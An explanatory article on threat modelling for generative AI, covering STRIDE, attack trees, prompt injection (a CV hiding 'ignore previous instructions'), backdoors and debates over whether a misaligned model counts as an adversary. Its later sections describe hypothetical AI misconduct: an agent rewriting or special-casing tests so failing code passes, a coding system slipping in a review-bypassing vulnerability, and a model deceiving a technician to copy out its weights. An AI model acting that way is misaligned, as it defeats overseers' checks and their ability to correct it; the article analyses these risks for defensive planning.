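# Threat modelling for generative AI: malicious users and rogue AI systems

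## What is a threat model?

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, preferably before anything goes wrong, how someone or something could harm a system and what its makers should do about it. It produces a threat model, which describes what the makers want to protect, from which adversaries, and what goals, access and abilities those adversaries have. The practice comes from computer security, and developers of generative AI (AI that produces text, program code or images on request) have adopted both the method and the term. The two adversaries they discuss most are people who use an AI model to cause harm and AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. The usual view is that the first is the short-term threat and the second is further off.

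### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a jeweller keeps precious stones in a safe. The stones are an asset, meaning something worth protecting. The adversary is whoever or whatever the jeweller assumes will try to cause harm, such as a burglar or an employee with debts. The adversary's goal matters because a thief who wants to sell the stones behaves differently from a rival who wants to ruin the shop. Access is what the adversary can already reach, and capability is what the adversary is able to do. People often confuse the two, but a master locksmith in another city could open the safe and has no way to reach it, while the shop's cleaner can reach the safe but doesn't know how to open it.

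A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, such as keeping the combination on a slip of paper under the till. A trust boundary is a point where something passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and most checks belong there. In the shop, it is the door between the sales floor and the back office. In software, data and commands cross the boundary. For example, a bank's login page passes whatever a stranger types to the machines that keep the accounts.

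*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft's own product teams, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. An attack is narrower, because it requires a malicious intruder who exploits a vulnerability to make such an event happen. An accidental fire is therefore a threat to the jeweller's stock but not an attack on it.

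### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, condenses threat modelling into four questions. To answer "What are we working on?", the team describes the system as it really runs, usually with a diagram of its parts, the data that flows between them and the trust boundaries. The team then lists the threats in answer to "What can go wrong?" and decides how to handle each one, which can mean accepting it, in answer to "What are we going to do about it?". Because systems change, the team returns repeatedly to the last question, "Did we do a good enough job?". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, values the questions mainly as a common language across a business. His version of the last question leaves out "enough". The Manifesto's wording seems more realistic, since no team can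 know that its list of threats is complete.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto also warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends drawing a system in several ways because no single view is ideal. This advice is relevant to the debate about AI, in which people tend to sort threats by adversary.

### STRIDE

The second question is the hard one for beginners. Trainers at Microsoft used to ask engineers simply to brainstorm threats, but found that this went much better when they structured it with STRIDE, the six categories that Kohnfelder and Garg had proposed. Each category is a way of violating one of the security properties that Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists.

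- Spoofing is impersonation, and it defeats authentication, the check on who somebody is. In the classic case a web page copies a login screen exactly and collects the passwords that people type into it.
- Tampering means changing data or code without the right to do so, on a disk or on its way across a network. It defeats integrity.
- Repudiation means doing something and being able to deny it afterwards. If a user deletes a sensitive file on a machine that keeps no log, nobody can prove who did it.
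- Information disclosure defeats confidentiality: someone reads a file that she had no permission to open, or listens in on unencrypted traffic.
- Denial of service defeats availability. An attacker floods a server with packets until it crashes, or fills its storage so that nobody else can use it.
- Elevation of privilege defeats authorisation, the rules on who may do what. An ordinary user acquires an administrator's powers and, in effect, joins the trusted part of the system.

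For each part of the diagram and each flow across a trust boundary, an engineer asks which of the six STRIDE threats could occur there. Each category has its own set of defences, so naming the threat suggests what to do about it. However, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* cautions that the categories overlap a good deal, since someone who has elevated her privileges can then tamper with data.

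Kohnfelder and Garg themselves pointed out a more serious gap. They put the "rogue administrator" outside the six categories, among the problems that software alone cannot solve. An administrator has nearly unlimited powers by design, and when one turns against the system "there is very little we can do". STRIDE works best against people who lack permission and is much less useful against a person or system that already has it.

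### Attack trees

STRIDE yields a list of separate threats, whereas real attacks combine several steps and offer the attacker a choice of routes. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing them as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. His example is a safe, here slightly shortened:

- Open the safe
  - pick the lock
  - cut the safe open
  - install it badly in the first place, so as to open it easily later
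  - learn the combination
    - find it written down
    - get it from the owner
      - bribe the owner
      - threaten the owner
      - eavesdrop: listen to a conversation AND get the owner to say the combination during it

Most branches are alternatives, so only one of them has to succeed, but the eavesdropper's two steps must both succeed. An analyst can calculate the cost of the goal by assigning a cost to every end point and working upwards, taking the lowest cost where branches are alternatives and adding the costs where all steps are necessary.

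The arithmetic lets a defender test a defence before paying for it. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Suppose the owner of the stones pays the person who knows the combination so well that the bribe would have to be $80,000. The cost of opening the safe then rises only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead. Schneier makes the same point about PGP, an e-mail encryption program. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, when an attacker could far more easily install a program that records what they type.

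Which branches of an attack tree matter depends on who is attacking, so Schneier complains that "secure" has no meaning without an answer to the question "Secure from whom?" Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison. Terrorists may be willing to die, while bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail.

### The cryptographer's adversary

Cryptographers had given that question an exact form sixteen years earlier. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) studied public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob with his public function E_B, but only Bob can decrypt it. They assumed that nobody can break this encryption, then considered a very simple protocol, or fixed sequence of messages. Alice sends Bob a secret M as E_B(M), along with both their names, unencrypted. Bob decrypts the message and confirms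 receipt by sending M back, encrypted for Alice as E_A(M).

This protocol is safe against an adversary who only listens, because everything she records is encrypted. If she can also intercept messages and send her own, she can learn the secret without breaking the encryption. She stops Alice's message, replaces Alice's name on the outside with her own, and passes it on to Bob. Bob follows the protocol. He decrypts M, encrypts it for the person who appears to have sent it, and so sends it to the adversary in a form she can read.

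The remedy is to encrypt the sender's name along with the message, so that Alice sends E_B(M, Alice). If the saboteur forwards this as her own, the encrypted name no longer matches the name on the outside. Dolev and Yao proved that this version withstands anything their saboteur can do. More surprisingly, they showed that an additional layer of encryption makes it breakable again. If Alice sends E_B(E_B(M), Alice) and Bob replies in the same style, the saboteur can take Bob's reply, wrap it in a message of her own and send it to Alice. Alice decrypts it as the protocol requires and returns the contents in a form that the saboteur can decrypt. The saboteur then has M under one remaining layer of encryption, which she removes through a second round with Alice.

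This saboteur can obtain any message that crosses the network. She is also a legitimate user who can start a conversation with anyone, and others may start conversations with her. Researchers call her the "Dolev-Yao adversary" and still use her as the standard opponent when they analyse protocols formally.

The middle item on that list, legitimate use, proved very important. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, examined a well-known procedure that two computers use to confirm each other's identity. Each sends the other a fresh random number, locked so that only the intended partner can read it and send it back. Lowe let the intruder be an ordinary user whom Alice might contact in good faith. When Alice does, the intruder unlocks her number, relocks it for Bob and poses as Alice. Bob's reply includes his own random number, locked for Alice,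 so the intruder can't read it. She forwards the reply to Alice, who is expecting such a message from her. Alice unlocks Bob's number and sends it back to the intruder, who passes it to Bob and so convinces him that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, he will then accept the intruder's order to transfer £1,000 out of Alice's account. Adding Bob's name to his reply stops the attack.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* notes that the protocol had been public for 17 years by then. There was even a published proof that it was correct, but the proof assumed that participants do not divulge secrets, and Alice divulges one to a partner she has no reason to distrust.

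### What generative AI changes

Threat modelling grew up around software that does the same thing every time. With generative AI, the same input can produce different outputs, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and software then usually draws one at random. In practice, outputs still vary when the operator turns this randomness off, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch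 size can alter the order of addition.

Thinking Machines goes on to explain that engineers can remove this source of variation. That would make a failure repeatable, and so easier to investigate, but not predictable. People can phrase one request in countless ways, and a model that refuses one phrasing may comply with the next. A writer in Infosecurity Magazine therefore argues that only statistical assurances are possible for such systems. Microsoft points out that even a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It advises teams to rank threats by severity and use likelihood only to decide what form the response should take.

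A second change concerns the trust boundary. Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data, so a properly programmed database never executes what a visitor types into a form. A language model receives both as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. This is called prompt injection. Developers can train a model to give less weight to such text, or mark the text as data, but nothing inside current models enforces the separation between instructions and data.

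A threat model also depends on what counts as harm. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing it and breaking into it. Suppose a customer logs in to an AI service under her own name, asks the model for a program that will cripple a hospital's computers, and gets one. She has impersonated nobody, altered no data and read nothing that was closed to her. None of the six STRIDE categories describes what went wrong with the service, because the victim is outside it. A threat model can cover this misuse only if it counts public safety among the assets to be protected. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, asks how to keep AI agents secure but excludes their misuse for cyberattacks, for which it refers readers to other guidance on "dual-use" models.

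### A coding agent

An agent is a model set up to take actions with tools over many steps. NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It says such a system may run with little or no human oversight.

Suppose a company that sells accounting software gives its engineers a coding agent. An engineer asks the agent to fix how the software rounds invoice totals. The agent searches the company's code repository, which stores every version of the program, and reads a customer's bug report and the online manual for a third-party software library. Then it edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. It does this with two credentials, a key that lets it write to the repository and another for the rented computers that run the tests.

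The obvious assets are the source code, the credentials and any customer data in the bug reports or test files. Microsoft urges teams to include less tangible assets, such as the integrity of an agent's instructions and actions. These matter here because a faulty change that looks right will affect the accounts of every customer who installs the next version. The logs are also an asset, since nobody can reconstruct what the agent did without them. If the agent can reach the internet, the assets also include the computers of people who have no dealings with the company.

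The trust boundaries lie at these points:

- where outside text, such as the manual or the bug report, joins the engineer's request in the material that the model reads;
- where the model's output stops being text and becomes a command that a tool carries out;
- where the agent's edits enter the version of the code that customers will receive, with or without a human reviewer in between;
- where the machine on which the agent runs connects to the rest of the company's network and to the internet;
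- where the company's code and requests go out to the firm that supplies the model, and its answers come back.

At the first of these, the company can't rely on the model to tell the engineer's instructions from a stranger's. The second is more promising, because ordinary software there can refuse a command regardless of how the model came to produce it. If the agent's key gives access only to the invoicing repository, the agent can't use it to reach the payroll code, whatever the model has read.

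## Who can be the adversary of an AI system?

The accounting company's coding agent could cause harm in at least four ways. One of the company's own engineers could ask it for a program that steals passwords. A stranger could hide instructions in a bug report the agent reads. Someone at the model's supplier could have tampered with the model beforehand. Or the model could take a harmful action that no person asked for. Specialists agree that the people in these examples are adversaries but disagree about whether the model can be one, and their answer affects which threats they look for.

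### Malicious users, third parties and insiders

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) distinguishes the malicious user from the malicious third party. A malicious user wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. An input that achieves this is a jailbreak. A malicious third party attacks an honest user through the data her AI system processes. For example, the attacker might send her an email containing a prompt injection that makes her virtual assistant forward her other emails to him.

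The two adversaries work under different constraints. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a malicious user doesn't need stealth, so he can type in a page of gibberish if that works. He does have reason to hide if the developer monitors conversations for misuse. A third party may have to be more careful, because the honest user might notice a strange email and delete it. A developer can respond to a malicious user by closing his account, but a third party doesn't need an account with the developer to send the email.

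A malicious user and an outside attacker can use the same technique. Carlini and colleagues altered images so that a model processing them produced abusive text. A malicious user could upload such an image himself, or an attacker could leave it on a website where an honest user might copy it.

Insiders and suppliers can also alter the model itself. NIST lists models with "intentionally placed backdoors" separately from attacks through data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An employee of the developer could plant one, and every company that rents the model would receive it.

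Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should state which adversaries, including insiders, their security measures are meant to stop. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists the Code's measures against insiders. Developers should run background checks on people who could read or change an unreleased model, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. The same list includes a measure against the model itself. Developers should keep models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the developer's computers.

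Security researchers have not always treated the model as a possible adversary. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, described three roles for it, none of which is an adversary: a target that people attack, a tool that they use to attack others, and a "fool" that harms security unintentionally, for instance by leaking private data or writing insecure code.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

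The AI company Google DeepMind did include the model among the adversaries. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's approach to preventing harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They describe four areas of risk and name the main driver of each:

- Misuse occurs when a user "intentionally instructs" an AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not want it to do. The driver is that "the user is an adversary". A hacker who gets help with an attack on a power station is an example.
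- Misalignment occurs when the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer", and here "the AI is an adversary". For example, a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although it knows that they are wrong.
- Mistakes are cases in which the system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" without knowing that they would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The driver is the complexity of the real world. An agent that runs a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
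- Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Nobody could have prevented them "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". The drivers are things like incentives and culture. One example is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities.

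Shah and colleagues group risks by the defences each needs, so it matters to them who has bad intent. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI system's mistakes, where there is no adversary, as on people's. They also think severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks, which also lack an adversary, often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply alone. Shah and colleagues therefore leave both areas aside and concentrate on misuse and misalignment, the two that involve an adversary.

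Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" much more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. They count behaviour as misaligned if a system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict it, even if the system cannot put it into words.

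An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Suppose a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. This is a mistake, because the joke would normally be funny and the harm depends on information unavailable to the model.

Under this definition, a system that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned. So is a chatbot that learned to praise arguments its user likes because human raters rewarded agreement. Shah and colleagues also include a stock-trading system that "honestly believes" its insider trading is legitimate, because its training rewarded undetected fraud. The definition also covers harm that the system does not try to hide.

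"The AI is an adversary" seems too strong a label for much of this. The loan system won't look for a way round its developers if they try to correct it. The label fits better in another of their examples, a system that writes code and earns a reward for each change the company deploys. The system learns to get its changes accepted, which isn't quite the same as learning to write good code. At first it takes shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and give it more permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. By then it is acting on interests that conflict with those of the reviewers.

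### Does a threat require intent?

Security specialists often call an adversary a "threat actor", and some of them reserve the term for people. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2023) defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". To apply this to a model, one would have to establish that it has intentions and that they are malicious. But the British officials depart from their own definition when they warn that generative AI allows almost anyone to pose a threat through "malicious use, misuse or mishap", since a mishap involves no intent. Kohnfelder and Garg's older definition includes accidents.

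*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) makes the most careful case for tying security to intent. It defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It classifies "misaligned objectives" as a safety issue, along with software bugs and specification errors. The adversaries it lists for security are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

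Accidents and attacks require different tools, and Lin and colleagues worry that research and regulation will suffer if people confuse the two. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs from hers, he knows that noise has garbled the message. This doesn't help against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and calculates a new checksum to match. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

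That is a good reason to separate noise from Eve, but it doesn't settle where a misaligned model belongs. The checksum fails because Eve can take it into account, not because she is malicious. A model may also be able to take the company's tests into account. If its training has rewarded it for code that passes them, it may produce code that passes and is still wrong. To choose a defence, the company needs to know whether the source of the trouble adapts to its checks, and it can find that out without deciding whether a model has intentions.

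In its 2026 request for information, NIST counts "uncompromised models" among the security risks of AI agents, alongside hostile data and planted backdoors. Such models may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability even though nobody has attacked them, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. In announcing the request, NIST referred to actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats, and that familiar security principles still apply but need adapting.

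*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, is about AI systems that attack the computers they run on at the direction of a human or another AI. It notes that the vast majority of the work on defences would also help if a model began attacking without anyone directing it. If so, a defender loses little by adding the model to the list of adversaries, however "adversary" is defined.

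Others drop the requirement of intent. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that the US government's definition of an insider threat covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who loses a classified laptop is a risk whatever she intended. They argue that an AI model with access to secret networks poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider, and that existing programmes may miss this risk because most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". This is a good reason to monitor the model, but it doesn't show that the model is an adversary, because the same reasoning would make the employee who lost her laptop an adversary too.

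The looser criterion would cover even agents that are merely unreliable. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a comment on NIST's request, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes. It concludes that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". Unreliable agents can indeed damage security, but nothing directs random failures towards the gaps in a company's defences, so repeated testing gives a fair idea of how often they will happen. Testing gives a much poorer idea of what a system will do if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

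*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an extreme version of such a system, the "agentic insider threat". It has no outside adversary, passes every safety evaluation and misbehaves only after release. According to the survey, no evaluation before release can detect it. That follows from how the survey defines the threat and is not evidence of how common such agents are.

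A defender should treat a system as an adversary if it pursues a goal that conflicts with hers and adjusts its behaviour when she obstructs it. This criterion, which requires more than harm but does not require malice, is probably the most useful one. A court assigning blame may still need to ask about intent.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a stranger files a bug report with a hidden instruction to send the company's credentials to a web address, and the coding agent obeys. The two sides mostly agree that the stranger is the adversary and the agent is his means of attack. Lin and colleagues treat prompt injection as a security problem, and people who look only at behaviour would not object. If the company deletes the bug report and starts the agent afresh, the agent returns to its work of rounding invoices.

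The case is harder to place in DeepMind's areas, because their definition of misuse requires a user who gives harmful instructions, and the only user here is an honest engineer. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues describe misuse more broadly as a human deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, which would cover the stranger. They also say their definition is similar to one from a 2018 report on malicious use, which includes people who compromise someone else's system. They acknowledge that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

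Now suppose no stranger is involved. The engineer asks the agent to get the failing tests to pass, and it rewrites the tests so that they accept the wrong totals. Nobody meant any harm, so under the British definition there is no threat. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety failure, while NIST would call it a security risk because the agent has damaged the integrity of the code. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if training had rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, but a mistake if the old totals looked wrong only because nobody had told the agent about a change in tax law.

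The company can learn more by locking the test files. If the agent then repairs the rounding, or reports that it can't, the company no longer needs to consider it an adversary. If the agent instead writes code that recognises the exact invoices used in the tests and returns the expected totals only for those, it has worked around a defence. The company should assume that it will work around the next one too, even though it does not mean the company any harm.

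Shah and colleagues describe the third case, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's computers. They regard this as a combination of misuse and misalignment and would start with the defences against both. That seems sensible, although the person here carries out the AI system's plan instead of instructing the system, as a person does in misuse.

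A defender who insists on intent would still find a threat actor in this story, the accomplice. But arresting him would leave the model free to look for another, and it might not need a criminal at all. It could tell an honest technician that the transfer was a routine backup. No human in the story would then have bad intent, so a threat model that counts only ill-intentioned humans as adversaries would miss the attack.

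### What makes an AI "rogue"?

People who do regard an AI system as a possible adversary often speak of "rogue AI", but they don't agree on what it means. In a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Under this definition, a system can be potentially rogue even if it has never harmed anyone.

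A rogue AI, as Bengio uses the term, may be doing exactly what its builder wanted. He says the fastest route to one is for a person with the necessary skills to build it on purpose and give it the goal of destroying humanity. A rogue AI could also come about by accident, because a system that pursues a goal sets itself subgoals. In Bengio's example, a military AI ordered to destroy the enemy's computer networks works out that it needs more data and experience, and comes to treat people as obstacles. The term therefore covers both an extreme form of misuse and an extreme form of misalignment.

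Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions. The EU's Code of Practice refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that ignores a shutdown command for an hour, until an engineer cuts its power, might meet the EU's definition but not the report's.

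*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many more definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. A statement that experts signed in Shanghai in 2025 includes catastrophic and existential risks in its definition. Some definitions refer to human control and others to human oversight.

Loss of control doesn't always involve an adversary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls it passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because their competitors are doing the same. This resembles what DeepMind calls structural risks. Loss of control is active when the systems themselves circumvent or oppose human oversight. DeepMind counts the unintended form of active loss of control as misalignment.

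Most of these definitions describe possible outcomes, but a defender needs to recognise the adversary earlier. A more useful definition for threat modelling is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and user did not set, without their permission. This requires neither malice nor a catastrophe. It includes the model that recruits an accomplice and excludes Bengio's obedient weapon, which is a case of misuse. A hijacked agent also fits the definition, but its goals come from an attacker, who is the adversary to plan for. The agent that tampers with its tests is a borderline case, because the engineer asked for passing tests but would not have allowed the agent to get them this way.

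## How is a threat model for malicious users built?

The developer has to work out who could do serious damage with the model's help and what has stopped them so far. Shah and colleagues describe the aim as a realistic account of the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect from each. The developer chooses a harm, ranks the people who might attempt it, breaks their route into stages and finds the stage where each of them gets stuck. If the model would get them past that stage, the developer decides how capable the model may become before it needs stronger safeguards.

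### Harms, actors and stages

A general-purpose model could contribute to many harms, so developers have to choose which ones to focus on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, sets five criteria for this choice. The model's ability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

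Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. OpenAI deals with political persuasion, which does not meet them, through its usage rules instead. It is still studying nuclear weapons, where fissile material is hard to get and much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

Suppose the harm is an attack that disables hospital computers across a large region. The possible attackers differ in skill, money and persistence. A teenager with a grudge has a free evening and no training. A criminal gang has some skilled members and a budget, but it wants a profit and will choose other targets if hospitals prove difficult. A state's intelligence service can employ specialists for years and doesn't need the attack to make money.

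An attacker's persistence is easy to overlook. If each attempt to jailbreak a model has an independent 1% chance of working, a teenager who gives up after five attempts has about a 5% chance of success, while a gang that makes 300 has a 95% chance.

The gang then has to get into the hospitals' networks, reach the machines that patients depend on, and keep them out of action while staff try to restore them. If the chances are 20%, 1% and 50%, each assuming the gang has completed the previous stage, the chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%. This is one branch of an attack tree, with probabilities in place of Schneier's costs.

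The gang's main obstacle is the second stage, reaching the right machines. A model that doubles the gang's chance of getting into the networks raises its overall chance of success to 0.2%, while one that raises its chance at the second stage from 1% to 5% raises the overall chance to 0.5%. Help with the ransom note makes no difference, because the gang can already write one. The teenager would get stuck much earlier, and the intelligence service might be able to carry out the whole attack without AI but refrain for political reasons.

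OpenAI uses the same approach for biological weapons. It divides the process into five stages, from the initial idea to release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each.

### Does the model remove the obstacle?

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with an AI system than without it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the investigation into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

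A threat is plausible if the system can do the harmful thing even once. Developers test this with a red team, a group of people who play the adversary. A near miss can be enough to establish plausibility. A failure is harder to interpret, since a better prompt or an extra tool might have changed the result. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to the prompt improved a model's performance. Shah and colleagues cite a larger improvement, in which researchers raised a model's score on one cybersecurity test up to twentyfold, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason in steps. For this reason, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

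Performance is how well, cheaply and reliably the system does the harmful task compared with the alternatives. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The exercise caught policymakers' attention, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it showed that misuse was plausible without measuring uplift. Later studies made such comparisons, and Goldstein and Sastry call the resulting picture "messier".

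Some harms are easier to study. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that the model would be useful to someone who wanted to fake public opinion.

Nobody can ethically run such an experiment with a biological weapon, so developers rely on substitutes, such as examinations, practice tasks for agents, and trials in which volunteers attempt a difficult but harmless task with the model's help. The trials are probably the most informative, because a model can answer every examination question and still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Shah and colleagues point out that the question is often vague. Before anyone can test whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur build a bioweapon, someone has to decide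 how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

Observed use is what people do with the system once it is available. Developers can monitor their own services, while journalists and researchers collect cases from elsewhere. These cases may show that the threat model had the wrong actor or activity. Goldstein and Sastry imagine analysts who expect terrorists to ask a model about chemicals, but find them using it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. They also recall that in the 1980s, US officials feared the Soviet Union would break into American networks if encryption code became public. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

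A lack of observed misuse is weak evidence of safety, since malicious users try to avoid notice. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for a first case of the most severe harms before deciding what to do.

### Expected harm

A simple calculation brings these pieces together:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that each makes an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

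The table applies it to invoice fraud, in which a criminal tricks a company into paying a false bill, and to the attack on the hospitals. The numbers are again invented and cover one year.

| | Actors | Chance of attempt | Chance of success | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud without the model | 100,000 | 10% | 20% | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Invoice fraud with the model | 100,000 | 10% | 30% | $5,000 | $15 million |
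| Hospital attack without the model | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Hospital attack with the model | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | $10 billion | $500 million |

The model adds $5 million a year to the expected harm from fraud and $400 million a year to the expected harm from hospital attacks. Yet fraud would look like the bigger problem to someone who only counted incidents, because a typical year would have 3,000 successful frauds and no successful attack on the hospitals. Such an attack would succeed about once in twenty years.

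The calculation assumes that the model doesn't change the chance of an attempt, although an easier attack may tempt more people. If that chance doubled to 2%, the expected harm from hospital attacks with the model would be $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out how defenders use the same model. If hospitals used it to find and repair their weaknesses, attacks might be less likely to succeed.

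A less obvious assumption is that willingness and skill are unrelated. Suppose that, before the model is available, ten of the 1,000 potential attackers are experts with a 10% chance of success, and the other 990 have no chance at all. Their average chance of success is 0.1%, as in the table. Ten people make an attempt. The expected harm is zero if all of them are unskilled and $10 billion if they are the ten experts, even though the averages are the same in both cases.

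People with the skill to cause a catastrophe probably seldom want to. If so, a model that gives that skill to people who already want to cause one is more dangerous than averages across all actors suggest. This is the best reason to consider each type of actor separately.

The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Analysts have no record that would let them tell a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.01% chance, and the difference changes the result tenfold. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting losses.

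### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. For misuse, Shah and colleagues place it where access to the model would significantly increase an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. A developer can argue that a model below the threshold is not capable enough to be dangerous, but has to show that the safeguards work once a model is above it. Developers can't test a model continuously, so they set the pass mark for their tests somewhat below the threshold to give themselves time to prepare.

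Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one concerning people with little training and the other concerning experts.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
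| What the model does for them | Significantly helps them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Gives them meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| More skilled actor | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | An expert |
| What the model does for them | Replaces a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
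| Basis for comparison | For the skilled team, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | For novices, the tools of 2021 |

Anthropic defines its skilled team more precisely, as one with money and trained staff that, without the model, would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. An evaluator can at least test whether a model can do what such a specialist does. OpenAI also counts a model as crossing its higher threshold if it could complete the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

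Shah and colleagues are less specific about actors. They give help for an amateur as an example of a threshold, and they expect developers to revise thresholds as AI and society's defences change.

Comparing each model with a fixed year shows how small increases in risk add up. Suppose each new model raises the gang's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, no release looks like a large step, even though five releases raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.6%.

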